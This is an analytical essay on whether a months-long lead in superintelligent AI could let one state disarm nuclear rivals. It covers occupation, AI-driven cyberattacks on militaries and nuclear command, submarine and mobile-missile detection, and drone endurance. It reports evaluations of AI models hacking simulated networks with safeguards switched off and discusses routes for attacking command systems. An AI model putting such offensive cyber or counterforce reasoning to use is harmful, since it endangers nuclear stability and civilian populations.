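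In Afghanistan the technology gap was far wider, since the Taliban had no air force, satellites or armed drones. In late 2001 they tried to hold cities and front lines, and American aircraft and Afghan allies defeated them in about two months. In his 2005 book *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft counted the war as an American victory won within a few months, and contrasted it with the Soviet Union's ten-year failure there. A review in the *Small Wars Journal* pointed out that the Americans were still fighting several years later. The Taliban had turned to guerrilla war from a sanctuary in Pakistan, and in August 2021 they took Kabul. This outcome fits Arreguín-Toft's theory fairly well, since the Taliban lost while they fought directly and won after they stopped, but it undermines his coding of the war, because the winner depends on the year in which the researcher stops counting.

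Both wars involved three separate tasks: destroying an army, holding territory and making a government obey. The table covers these tasks in five wars. In one of them, Italy returned to Ethiopia in 1935 with aircraft and mustard gas. It took the capital in seven months but faced guerrillas until British and Ethiopian troops drove it out.

| War | Army destroyed | Territory held | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
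| Britain and Egypt in Sudan, 1896–99 | Yes | Yes, until 1956 | Replaced |
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–41 | Yes | Mainly towns and roads | Emperor fled but never surrendered |
| United States in Vietnam, 1965–73 | No, the North replaced its losses | Only in part | Signed a peace agreement, then broke it |
| United States in Afghanistan, 2001–21 | Yes, within months | Cities, and part of the countryside | Replaced, but the replacement collapsed |
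| United States and Israel in Iran, 2026 | Air force and most of the navy | Not attempted | Survived |

Technology helped most with the first task and less with the third, because a government can decide that almost any punishment is better than giving in. A weaker state can also put pressure on its attacker without winning a battle, as Iran did by disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences classes such economic pressure as an indirect approach.

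### Occupation by machines

Superintelligence might change this record by removing three limits on strong states: cost, casualties and information. Casualties are the easiest to remove, because robots could replace soldiers and voters would then have one less reason to end a war. But the United States left Afghanistan even though no American had died in combat there for the 18 months before the final evacuation began. The Taliban had agreed to leave American troops alone, and renewed fighting would have killed some of them, but many Americans had also stopped believing that the war would achieve anything.

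A common rule of thumb, which the RAND analyst James Quinlivan popularised in the 1990s, is that controlling a hostile population takes 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. For China that would be 28 million. If a robot could replace two soldiers because it never sleeps, the occupier would need 14 million robots, or nearly five years of output at three million humanoids a year. Drones and cameras might reduce the number a lot. Such an occupation is physically possible, but it might take too long, since five years is longer than the lead Aschenbrenner describes.

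AI would make the greatest difference in gathering information. The soldiers in Lyall and Wilson's study knew little because they sat inside vehicles and didn't speak the language. An AI that can understand every dialect, monitor every phone and recognise every face could gather more information about a village than any foot patrol, in which case their finding would no longer apply. China's government already watches the Uyghurs of Xinjiang in a similar way, though it also relies on mass detention and a very large police force on its own territory. Surveillance can also fail badly. In October 2023 Hamas fighters used cheap drones to knock out cameras and remote-controlled guns on the Gaza border, after Israeli officials had dismissed warnings of an attack.

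Mack's explanation would also be much weaker. If an occupation cost little and killed none of the occupier's citizens, it wouldn't compete with other goals, and a government that thought the future of the world was at stake wouldn't treat the war as a minor one anyway. Arreguín-Toft's explanation would weaken too, but would still partly hold. Guerrillas need somewhere to hide and people to support them. Swarms of sensors could stop them from hiding in forests and mountains, but not from sheltering in a neighbouring country that the occupier is afraid to enter.

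His most worrying finding, about barbarism, would still apply. He expects strong states to win when they answer guerrilla war with violence against civilians, because guerrillas can't survive without the people around them. In southern Africa the British put Boer families in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, and the guerrillas eventually surrendered. Human soldiers sometimes refuse such orders or tell journalists about them, but machines would do so only if designed to.

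A leader that had destroyed a rival's nuclear weapons might not need to occupy the country. It would have to stop the rival from rebuilding them, either by sending inspectors or by attacking again whenever it saw a new weapons plant. After 1991, UN inspectors dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme and most of its chemical weapons without an occupation, though Iraq obstructed them for years and they left in 1998. Better surveillance would make this easier in a country the size of China, but the leader would have to keep watching as long as the rival's scientists knew how to build a bomb.

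## Whether hacking alone could disable a rival's military

Hacking needs no factories. Once an attacker has written a program that disables an air-defence network, copying it costs almost nothing, and the AI that found one weakness can run on computers the leading country already owns to look for thousands more. Hacking is therefore the most plausible way for a lead of "mere months" to be decisive, as in one version of Aschenbrenner's claim.

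Situational Awareness makes a stronger claim about hacking when the lead is shorter. With a lead of years, hacking would "cripple much of" a rival's forces, alongside drones and entirely new weapons. With a lead of months, it could shut down whole militaries. A few months of faster research adds only a few years' worth of progress at the ordinary pace, so the second claim requires AI to go within months from failing against well-defended networks to succeeding against nearly all of them.

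### What the attacker has to achieve

The attacker first needs a way to get instructions into the target's computers. If the network has no outside connection, that requires a person, a cable, a radio signal or a part tampered with before delivery. This access must last until the war starts, while the defenders update software, replace equipment and search for intruders. Many networks must then fail at about the same time, because the first failure warns the operators of the rest. The attacker also needs good reason to believe beforehand that all this will work.

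States have seldom disabled a rival's military by hacking alone. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, writes that cyber weapons have almost always been used tactically, despite decades of talk about strategic uses. Attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations, work within complicated secrecy rules, and assemble enough experts. He expects AI to help mainly by ending the shortage of experts. That would make simultaneous attacks much easier, since a leader could assign a separate team of AI hackers to every network. AI would help less with predicting the effects of an attack on a secret network that the attacker has never fully seen.

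### AI hackers in late 2026

AI has recently made the kind of jump in hacking ability that a military gap opening within months would require. Just Security reports that the security firm Irregular saw the best models' success rate on expert-level hacking problems rise from almost zero in mid-2025 to 60% by late autumn.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated networks without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on its hardest network so far, which has stronger security than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved it.

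GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts at a median cost of about $168, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Both successful models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. Models' success rate rose from zero to 100% within five months, though AISI thinks the July model might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

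A real military network would be much harder to hack. The simulated one is smaller than most corporate networks and had no security staff watching for intruders. A setup mistake also put the models in roughly the position of an attacker who is already inside the network but has no passwords. The test is good evidence that AI can move through a well-protected network, but not that it could get into one from outside or stay hidden for months.

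Outside the laboratory, AI has so far increased the number of known flaws more than it has changed the kinds of attack. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that big software companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month. Attackers have usually exploited only a few per cent of known flaws, and in early November experts had not yet seen exploitation rise along with discovery.

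Three weeks later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) did report a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. But these attacks exploited no new weaknesses, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. They succeeded because organisations had not fixed old ones.

Armed forces are slow to fix security flaws in their weapons. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that Pentagon testers had found serious flaws in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. A team of two got into one system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. In another case, officials had corrected only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment. If rival militaries are similar, a superhuman hacker would find many flaws to exploit in their conventional weapons.

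### The Viasat attack of 2022

The best-known cyberattack in support of an invasion came on 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale attack on Ukraine. Hackers whom Western governments identified as Russian broke into the control network of a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat and used by Ukraine's armed forces, among others. They overwrote essential data in tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

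The hack was a technical success. The attackers kept their access until they needed it and hit a large number of devices on schedule. Viktor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, at first described a huge loss of communications. He later said the army had used the service mainly as a backup to landlines, so the damage was much smaller than people had assumed. Terminals for Starlink, another satellite service, began to arrive four days after the attack, and Viasat sent out almost 30,000 replacement modems over the following weeks. The Russian army failed to take Kyiv and left the area after about five weeks.

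The attack also cut remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, probably unintentionally, so even a successful attacker had trouble confining the effects to the enemy.

Other cases are similar. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov studied the fighting in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2016 and found little sign that cyberattacks had influenced it. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. The US government has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, according to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, but bombers caused the destruction.

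Small teams of human specialists carried out these attacks, so they don't show the most that a superintelligence could do. Ukraine coped in 2022 partly because its landlines and mobile phones still worked. An attacker with a million AI hackers could also have attacked those networks, the railways, the power grid and the software in air-defence radars. If the attacker also had a strong army ready to move, a few days of confusion might be enough to win a conventional campaign.

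Hacking alone would fall well short of shutting down a rival's military, because technicians can reload software and replace broken equipment, and soldiers can fire rifles and most artillery without a network. It could give the attacker's existing forces a large, temporary advantage, but they would still have to defeat the rival's forces.

### Nuclear command and control

Nuclear forces need much less communication than an army at war, which depends on a constant flow of orders, maps and supply requests. Nuclear retaliation requires only that one short, authentic message reach a few crews. If the codes that authenticate the message are long, random and printed on paper in a safe, computing power doesn't help to guess them. Forging the message is then very hard, so an attacker would do better to block it.

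States protect their command systems partly by "air-gapping" them, which means leaving them with no connection to outside networks. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that a state can do this thoroughly, and that even an early superintelligence might struggle to disable a nuclear arsenal. Air-gapping isn't complete protection, since the Stuxnet worm reached computers in an Iranian plant with no internet connection. But people had to carry Stuxnet in, knowingly or not, and its makers needed years to prepare it.

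Redundancy is probably a bigger obstacle. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and nuclear deterrence, said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that the American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. States use different radio frequencies and software for their backups, and some of the equipment may not be digital. The next table shows how this affects an attacker who has to disable 150 systems, if each attack succeeds or fails independently.

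| Chance of disabling each system | Systems still working, on average | Chance that none still works |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15 | 1 in 7 million |
| 95% | 7.5 | 1 in 2,200 |
| 99% | 1.5 | 22% |
| 99.9% | 0.15 | 86% |

Disabling 90% of an enemy's networks would be a major success in a conventional war, but against a nuclear power the remaining 15 could be enough to order a launch. The task is easier than the table suggests in one respect. A country can order retaliation without most of its radars and satellites, so an attacker would not need to disable those. Failures may also not be independent. If many systems share a chip or a piece of software, a single flaw could disable them all.

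In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) considers an attack through such shared parts the kind most likely to tempt a state into a first strike. The attacker would have to infiltrate the supply chain for components like semiconductors, which takes many years. A state with a lead of only months would not have time for this unless its spies had already planted something that a new superintelligence could use.

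She also identifies command posts as a weak point. Governments keep them few and give them few links to prevent unauthorised launches, so losing them could cripple the whole network. But to reach them, an attacker would have to get within line of sight of encrypted radio links or tamper with guarded cables on the rival's territory, and better software doesn't provide physical access to those cables.

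Old hardware also gives some protection. The United States used eight-inch floppy disks in one nuclear communications system until 2019, and a machine with so few functions gives a hacker little to exploit. This protection is shrinking as states modernise. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes AI becoming increasingly integrated with nuclear command.

### Simple weapons and launches without orders

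In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib extend the argument about old hardware to the weapons themselves. They point out that the first nuclear bombs contained no computing equipment and that missiles can work with 1950s technology. American nuclear weapons are not on a network, so nobody can hack them directly. Goldstein and Salib think Aschenbrenner could still be right, and they name the systems that transmit launch orders as a possible target.

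That exception matters because a warhead that nobody can hack still deters nobody if its crew never receives an order. The simplicity of the weapons therefore protects a deterrent only if orders can always get through or the crew can act without them.

Some states have prepared for the second possibility. A British submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if the national leadership appeared to be gone.

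Goldstein and Salib suggest that a frightened state could go further and build a system that launches unless somebody cancels the launch at regular intervals. Cutting communications would then trigger retaliation, so the attacker would have to forge the cancelling signal instead. They say such a system would be extremely dangerous because an ordinary breakdown could start a nuclear war.

### An attack nobody can rehearse

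Winter-Levy regards hacking as the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and also the hardest to assess. He thinks it might delay a rival's response while other weapons destroyed its submarines and mobile launchers. But the attacker can't test its program on the real network, since the rival could mistake the test for the start of a war. It has to practise on a model, which is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of some of the most secret systems in the world. Staying inside the network for months also gives the rival time to discover the intrusion and respond.

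A cautious leader would find these doubts very hard to overcome, but Schneider cites war games suggesting that having a secret cyber weapon makes players overconfident. But Aschenbrenner's claim requires the attack to work, and an overconfident leader could just as easily start a war that destroys both countries.

The best reply in Aschenbrenner's defense is that a superhuman attacker would find paths nobody has imagined. A list of safeguards covers only the attacks its author thought of. AISI's test supports this on a small scale, since the models found routes that nobody had planted even though experts had reviewed the network's design. No one can safely promise that any nuclear command system is secure against superintelligence.

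The reply is less helpful to a president who has to decide whether to attack. The AI would have to find such a path into every system that mattered and convince people that all the paths would work when used. Spies could make its simulations much more accurate by stealing detailed designs, but people would still have to rely on the AI's own assurance that the attack would work. Some systems may also have no such path. Breaking into a connected computer is mostly a matter of skill and time, but a hacker can't break into a switch that takes no outside input, however long the rival goes without changing its systems.

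*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, which agrees with Aschenbrenner about the outcome, argues that nuclear weapons only give a state time to invest in better protection, and that a state without comparable AI won't do this fast enough. That may be right over several years, which supports the version of the claim with a longer timeline, but the argument gives little reason to think months would be enough.

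### Defenders with the same tools

A rival a few months behind would also have very capable AI and could use it to search its own networks for flaws. The rival would also benefit from some of the leader's work. Linux fixes are public, so if an American AI finds and reports a flaw, installing the update removes it from Chinese computers too.

Defenders fall behind in installing fixes. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that they can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker's AI can try thousands of things and fail at most of them, while a defender's AI that makes one bad change may stop a hospital or a radar from working. A small lead could also matter a lot. A defender who had checked AISI's network with the July model would have missed a way in that existed.

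But a rival can protect itself without matching the leader's AI. It can disconnect equipment, lay extra cables, send couriers and train crews to work by hand. Schneider notes that networks built to survive attack are slower and more expensive, so armed forces usually avoid such measures until they feel threatened. Preparations for a cyberattack give little warning, because satellites can't photograph them as they can a new missile factory. Still, Martin reports that China's top intelligence official had already voiced concern about the general danger by September 2026.

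## Finding submarines and mobile missiles

If hackers can't be sure of stopping a launch order, an attacker has to find and destroy the weapons themselves. Submarines at sea and missile launchers on the road are harder to find than silos and bomber bases because they move, but Aschenbrenner expects a superintelligence to design sensors that can locate them.

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radar within a few centimetres. Blue light gets farther, but even in clear ocean water it loses about half its strength every 20 metres. Low-frequency sound can travel thousands of kilometres, so navies hunt submarines mainly with sonar. They either listen for a submarine's noise (passive sonar) or send out a pulse and wait for the echo (active sonar). Active sonar can find a silent submarine, but the submarine hears the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echo, which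 gives the submarine time to leave.

### The sonar equation

A passive sonar detects a submarine if the noise that reaches it stands out enough from the background. Engineers write this as

signal excess = source level − transmission loss − noise level + array gain − detection threshold

or SE = SL − TL − NL + AG − DT. Every term is in decibels, a scale on which 10 decibels means ten times the power. Array gain is the benefit of combining many underwater microphones. The detection threshold is the margin the software needs to tell a submarine from noise. The sonar detects the submarine when SE is zero or more.

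If a submarine has a source level of 120 decibels, the sea has 70 decibels of noise, and a sonar has an array gain of 20 decibels and a detection threshold of 10, the sonar can detect the submarine as long as the sound loses no more than 120 − 70 + 20 − 10 = 60 decibels on the way. Sound that spreads evenly in all directions loses 20 × log₁₀ *r* decibels over *r* metres, so the sonar can detect the submarine up to 1,000 metres away.

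| Change | Loss the sonar can tolerate | Range | Area covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 dB | 1.0 km | 3.1 km² |
| Processing improves by 3 dB | 63 dB | 1.4 km | 6.3 km² |
| Processing improves by 30 dB | 90 dB | 32 km | 3,100 km² |
| Submarine becomes 10 dB quieter | 50 dB | 0.3 km | 0.3 km² |

A 3-decibel improvement doubles the area each sensor covers, so half as many fixed sensors can cover the same field. A moving searcher gains less, because the strip it sweeps becomes only 1.4 times as wide. In shallow water, where the surface and seabed trap the sound, each decibel gained or lost can change the detection range much more.

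Sound loss in real seas varies by more than most of these improvements. Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, reports in *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) that near the Chinese island of Hainan, a small change of direction can alter the loss by 20 to 30 decibels. The paper also cites a Chinese naval study of how far away American sensors could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a main exit to the Pacific.

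| American sensor | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed by a ship, all frequencies | 1–3 km | 3–46 km |
| Array towed by a ship, single tones | 1–6 km | 4–49 km |
| Large seabed array, all frequencies | 5–52 km | 50–89 km |
| Large seabed array, single tones | 30–63 km | 52–90 km |

The strait is about 250 kilometres wide, and missile submarines on patrol move slowly. Submarine builders have also been outpacing sonar designers, since the distances at which passive sonar can detect submarines seem to be shrinking despite better equipment. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

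### How many searchers it takes

Stefanick works through an American hunt for five missile submarines, Russian or Chinese, in about 3 million square kilometres of sea near their home coasts. Ten attack submarines search at 10 km/h and detect everything within 10 kilometres, without false alarms. Each sweeps 200 square kilometres an hour, so they would find five stationary submarines in 63 days. A moving submarine can slip into water that the searchers have already covered, which makes the chance of finding it

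*P* = 1 − e^(−*c*)

where *c* is the area swept divided by the area where the submarine might be. Sweeping an area equal to the whole sea gives a 63% chance, and three times that gives 95%. After about 180 days, the chance of having found all five is 77%. After 60 days it is about 10%.

A leader planning a surprise attack doesn't have 180 days. For a 99% chance of finding all five within one day, *c* has to be 6.2, which takes about 3,900 searchers. By comparison, the US Navy had 50 attack submarines in 2022. If the searchers were small drones that could hear only one kilometre, the leader would need 39,000. Robot factories might eventually build that many, so if we consider numbers alone, the problem is how quickly they could do it. If the rival's submarines became 10 decibels quieter, the leader would need about three times as many searchers.

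China's fleet is the most favourable case for Aschenbrenner's argument. Rear Admiral Brookes (2026), the head of US naval intelligence, counts six Chinese nuclear submarines with ballistic missiles, and some of them are normally in port. Their newest missiles can reach parts of the United States from waters close to China, so the submarines can threaten it without passing American sensors. American missile submarines have at least ten times as much ocean to hide in.

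### AI processing of sonar

Sanchez of MIT made rough calculations for each of the technologies that people most often expect to expose submarines. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) concludes that only one, AI processing of passive sonar, can improve detection, and that its gains are "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". An earlier summary by Sanchez bases this conclusion on what AI programs have achieved in unclassified research.

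The US Navy tested an AI-powered system for hunting submarines at the Rim of the Pacific exercise in 2026, according to Peck's *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (2026). Naval Today's *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter* (2026) says the system can be retrained quickly. That should be useful because sound travels differently in each sea and season, and *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) argues that warming is further changing how it travels.

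A superintelligence could go well beyond the published research, but for a given signal in given noise, mathematicians can work out the best possible detector, and no program can beat it. To detect more than that, the leader has to use more microphones or listen for longer. Doubling the number of microphones gains about 3 decibels at best, and so does listening four times as long for a steady noise. The sea limits both, because sound that arrives at distant microphones, or minutes apart, has changed too much on the way to combine well. Navies keep secret how close they already are to the best possible detector.

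False alarms are the other limit. Covering 3 million square kilometres with fixed sensors that can each detect a submarine within 10 kilometres would take about 15,000 sensors. If each checked for a submarine once a minute, the network would make 21.6 million checks a day. A false alarm rate of one in 10,000 checks would produce over 2,000 false alarms a day, and one in a million would still produce about 22, with only five submarines to find. Making the sensors less sensitive would reduce false alarms but miss more submarines.

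Software can discard many alarms that don't form a plausible path. But Stefanick points out that if false alarms are dense enough, a tracking program can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. A smarter program therefore can't always make up for poor measurements. The theory doesn't prove that tracking must fail, because the density at which a program loses its targets differs from system to system.

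### Magnets, radar and lasers

A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and existing sensors can detect the distortion at about one kilometre. It weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor must be eight times as sensitive to reach twice as far and a thousand times as sensitive to reach ten kilometres. Quantum magnetometers, which measure the field through its effect on atoms, might provide part of that increase in sensitivity. Some people claim they can detect a submarine at six kilometres, and an article from City St George's, University of London suggests that they could in theory do so at tens of kilometres.

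Pruet and colleagues mention another route: AI could discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Superconducting magnetic sensors are extremely sensitive but need heavy cooling. If they didn't, a navy could scatter them widely. As of February 2026, nobody had confirmed such a discovery.

Neither route changes the cube law, and the Earth's field fluctuates naturally. Once a sensor can measure those fluctuations clearly, more sensitivity no longer helps to distinguish the submarine's signal from them. Engineers can combine readings from several sensors to subtract the background they share, so clever engineering may still improve detection. Coy (2025), in the MIT thesis *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, expects quantum magnetometers to help find submarines, but probably not by enough to undermine nuclear deterrence.

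Radar can't see into the water, but it can detect changes on the surface. A moving submarine leaves a turbulent wake, which under some conditions reaches the surface and alters the pattern of ripples. American and Soviet scientists have studied this effect since the 1970s. The signal fades quickly if the submarine slows down or goes deeper, or if the wind picks up, and a missile submarine can stay deep and slow for almost its whole patrol. Stefanick finds no evidence that a satellite could reliably spot a deep, slow submarine without many false alarms.

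A laser beam has to travel down to the submarine and back, so even in clear sea only about a thousandth of the light survives if the submarine is 100 metres deep, and about a millionth if it is 200 metres deep. Clouds block the beam completely, and they cover between half and four-fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. By Stefanick's figures, a satellite would need about 2,000 powerful pulses a second to search a strip ten metres wide. At orbital speed it would cover 250 square kilometres an hour, hardly more than one attack submarine searches in the earlier example. Better lasers could widen the strip, but only with more pulses and more power.

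### Following submarines with drones

The attacker could avoid the search by following every submarine from its port. American attack submarines did this to the Soviet fleet, and a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled that the navy could "do a body count and know exactly where they were". It worked because the Americans were much quieter than the submarines they followed. The follower also needs to be fast, because passive sonar gives only the direction of a sound, and it has to manoeuvre to work out the distance without falling behind. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China. A superintelligence could design a quieter attack submarine, but a shipyard would take years to build one.

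Underwater drones are quicker to build, but most can't carry enough energy to follow a submarine for a whole patrol, so they would have to work in relays. Stefanick assumes a drone could call a replacement from ten kilometres away, so drones would have to be spaced ten kilometres apart across 10 million square kilometres of ocean. That would take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair.

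Stefanick calls this impractical. The number matters much less if robots can build robots, and longer-range drones would need fewer handovers. Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, lists a 40-metre Chinese design with a range of 18,500 kilometres, enough for 77 days at 10 km/h. But today's long-range drones mostly use noisy diesel engines, and a signal loud enough to reach another drone ten kilometres away can also warn the submarine. In O'Connor (2026), *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution blames "basic problems of physics" for the limits on communicating with underwater drones. A drone can avoid the problem by following in silence, but only until it has to report the submarine's position, which the attacker needs.

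The rival can use the same technology near its own coast, where it can lay cables and use active sonar without worrying about being heard. China is developing a network of seabed sensors, buoys, aircraft and satellites that feeds an AI system called the "Deep Blue Brain". Horowitz doubts that AI will make the oceans transparent, because underwater communication is difficult. He still considers the network a growing threat to American submarines.

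### Forecasts at ten times the speed

Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years, and Sanchez thinks a serious threat to them is highly unlikely in the coming decades. But *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 report from the Australian National University (ANU), judged that the oceans were at least likely to become transparent by the 2050s in most circumstances. *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020), an ANU account by one of the participants, says the group considered both new ways to detect submarines and new ways to hide them.

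These forecasts assume the usual pace of research. At ten times that pace, 20 years of progress takes two years and 30 years takes three, so even the period covered by the reassuring forecasts would pass within the lead Aschenbrenner describes. The faster pace matters only if submarines are safe because better sensors take a long time to invent, rather than because their signals disappear into the background.

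A submarine serves for about 40 years, and its hull and machinery are mostly fixed when it is built. If invention is the obstacle to finding submarines, a fast enough advance in sensing could therefore make an entire fleet obsolete before its owner could replace it. But in Pruet and colleagues' example, a century of undersea-sensing research takes ten calendar years, so a three-year lead would give the leader only 30 years' worth of research. The leader would also have to build the sensors and put them in the sea during those three years.

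The summary of Jones and Victor's report, in Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), says the laws of physics keep the seas far from transparent "for now". Since those laws won't change, "for now" makes sense only if they allow a better device, and the evidence is stronger against some devices than others. Light from a deep submarine is almost certainly too weak for any laser system to use reliably. The main obstacles to using very large numbers of microphones close to the submarine are production, placement and communication.

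### Missiles on the road

Russia and China each have more than a hundred truck-mounted launchers for intercontinental missiles. Radar passes through air, so a launcher in the open is much easier to see than a submarine, but it is difficult to keep in view. A launcher that drives at 60 km/h for ten minutes between two images can be anywhere within ten kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After half an hour, the area is about 2,800 square kilometres.

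Roads narrow the search a lot. At China's average road density, 314 square kilometres contains about 175 kilometres of road, and many of those roads couldn't bear a launcher's weight. The attacker also has to allow for the flight time of its own weapons. If a nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within five kilometres, four warheads would roughly cover the area a launcher could reach in ten minutes. If the missiles took half an hour to arrive, the attacker would need 36 warheads per launcher, unless something tracked the launcher and corrected their aim on the way.

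In 1991 the coalition had complete control of the air over Iraq but still failed to track down Iraq's mobile Scud missiles. Iraqi crews hid their launchers under bridges and in culverts, came out at night to fire, and drove off within minutes. Aircraft on patrol spotted launchers or launches 42 times but got close enough to a target to drop bombs only eight times. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, but the US Air Force couldn't confirm any of them in its own survey. Many of the targets were decoys or ordinary trucks. UN inspectors later found that they couldn't tell the best decoys from real launchers at more than about 25 yards.

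Iraq fired about five missiles a day in the first week or so and fewer than two a day afterwards, probably because the hunt forced its crews to spend more time hiding. A similar reduction would not be enough against nuclear missiles.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that sensors had improved so much that hiding no longer offered the protection it once had. Their main example for mobile missiles was North Korea, where they estimated that radar on satellites and aircraft could watch most of the roads. North Korea is a favourable case for their argument because it is small, has few good roads, and has sea on two sides from which aircraft can look in. China is about 80 times as large, and its air defences would keep most aircraft far from the interior.

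Satellites can observe any country. A radar satellite combines echoes from many points along its orbit into a sharp image, even at night and through cloud. If each satellite can usefully observe ground up to 1,000 kilometres away, about 160 perfectly spaced satellites would cover the Earth at any moment, and in practice a few hundred would be enough. Companies already operate thousands of communications satellites, so launching that many is feasible. However, a radar can produce detailed images of only a small part of the area within its view, and its echoes weaken steeply with distance. Continuous images of every important road would therefore require many more satellites or much more powerful ones, and building either is mainly a matter of production and time.

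Mountains block radar from low angles, but another satellite can cover the same area from a different angle. Tunnels are a more serious obstacle, and China reportedly has about 5,000 kilometres of them for its missile forces. CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* suggests that quantum gravity sensors could reveal tunnels, because an empty space has a slightly weaker gravitational pull than solid rock. But the effect at a satellite 500 kilometres up would be at least 10,000 times weaker than at 50 metres, so the sensors would have to be close to the ground in the rival's territory. The attacker could instead watch the entrances, since a launcher has to come out to fire, but it would need to know where every entrance is.

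Iran kept enough missiles through the 2026 bombing to continue threatening shipping, although its attackers had far better sensors than the 1991 coalition. But the attackers were not trying to disarm a nuclear power in a single strike, and a superintelligence would presumably do better than they did.

### All the targets at one moment

To carry out a disarming strike, the leader must know where every weapon is at the same time. The next table sorts the obstacles by whether the leader could remove them just by building more sensors.

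| Obstacle | Would more sensors remove it? |
|---|---|
| The size of the sea or the road network | Yes, if the leader can build and place them in time |
| Gaps between satellite images | Yes |
| Submarines quieter than the sea around them | Only by putting sensors closer, which takes many more of them |
| Seawater's absorption of radar and light | No |
| Natural changes in the magnetic field | Partly, because nearby sensors can subtract what they share |
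| Underwater signals that warn the submarine | No |
| Decoys | Partly, if different kinds of sensor look at the same object |
| Launchers inside tunnels | No, though sensors can watch the known entrances |

Suppose the leader tracks each of 100 launchers 95% of the time, and loses them independently of one another. All 100 are then in view only 0.6% of the time, but the leader can choose when to strike. If each hour's tracking is independent of the last hour's, all 100 will be in view about once a week. A leader that can wait therefore needs less reliable tracking than the 0.6% figure suggests.

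The leader still has to know when it is tracking every target. It could see 100 confirmed tracks on a screen when one is a decoy and the real launcher is in a tunnel, or when the rival has 101 targets. It also has to keep tracking them until its weapons arrive. A leader could shorten that wait by putting weapons close to the targets in advance, which is one reason Aschenbrenner expects so much from very small drones.

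## Small drones against nuclear forces and leaders

Aschenbrenner's disarming strike relies partly on millions or billions of mouse-sized drones. The months version of his argument relies partly on smaller swarms that threaten the rival's leaders, officials and their families. In Situational Awareness, he also imagines mosquito-sized drones that carry poison to every member of a nation.

Engineers can already build flying machines that weigh about 20 grams, as much as a house mouse, but keeping them in the air for long is much harder.

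### The energy budget

*Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (Zango and Lan, 2026), a review of drones under 50 grams, reports that a drone of 27 to 33 grams uses 7 to 10 watts, more than 95% of which goes to the motors. At the efficient end of that range, a 20-gram drone would need about 5 watts to hover.

Suppose 30% of its weight is battery. Good lithium batteries store about 200 watt-hours per kilogram, so six grams hold 1.2 watt-hours. The flight time is then

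1.2 watt-hours ÷ 5 watts = 0.24 hours, or about 14 minutes

At 18 km/h the drone would travel 4.3 kilometres. A bigger battery stores more energy but adds weight the drone has to lift. *Flying batteries* (2019) calculates that enlarging a given drone's battery stops lengthening its flight once the battery makes up two-thirds of the total weight. At that share, the 20-gram drone would fly for 32 minutes and have less than seven grams left for its motors, frame, camera, computer and cargo.

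Real machines perform about as the calculation predicts. The Crazyflie, a small research drone with four rotors, flew for 544 seconds in tests that *Hoverflie* (2026) describes. The Black Hornet, a tiny helicopter that soldiers use to look over walls, does better because of its relatively large rotor. Its third model weighs under 30 grams and has a range of two kilometres, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. Its top speed is 21 km/h, so a moderate headwind can stop it. The current model flies longer and in stronger wind, but it weighs 70 grams, according to Teledyne FLIR's *Black Hornet 4 PRS*.

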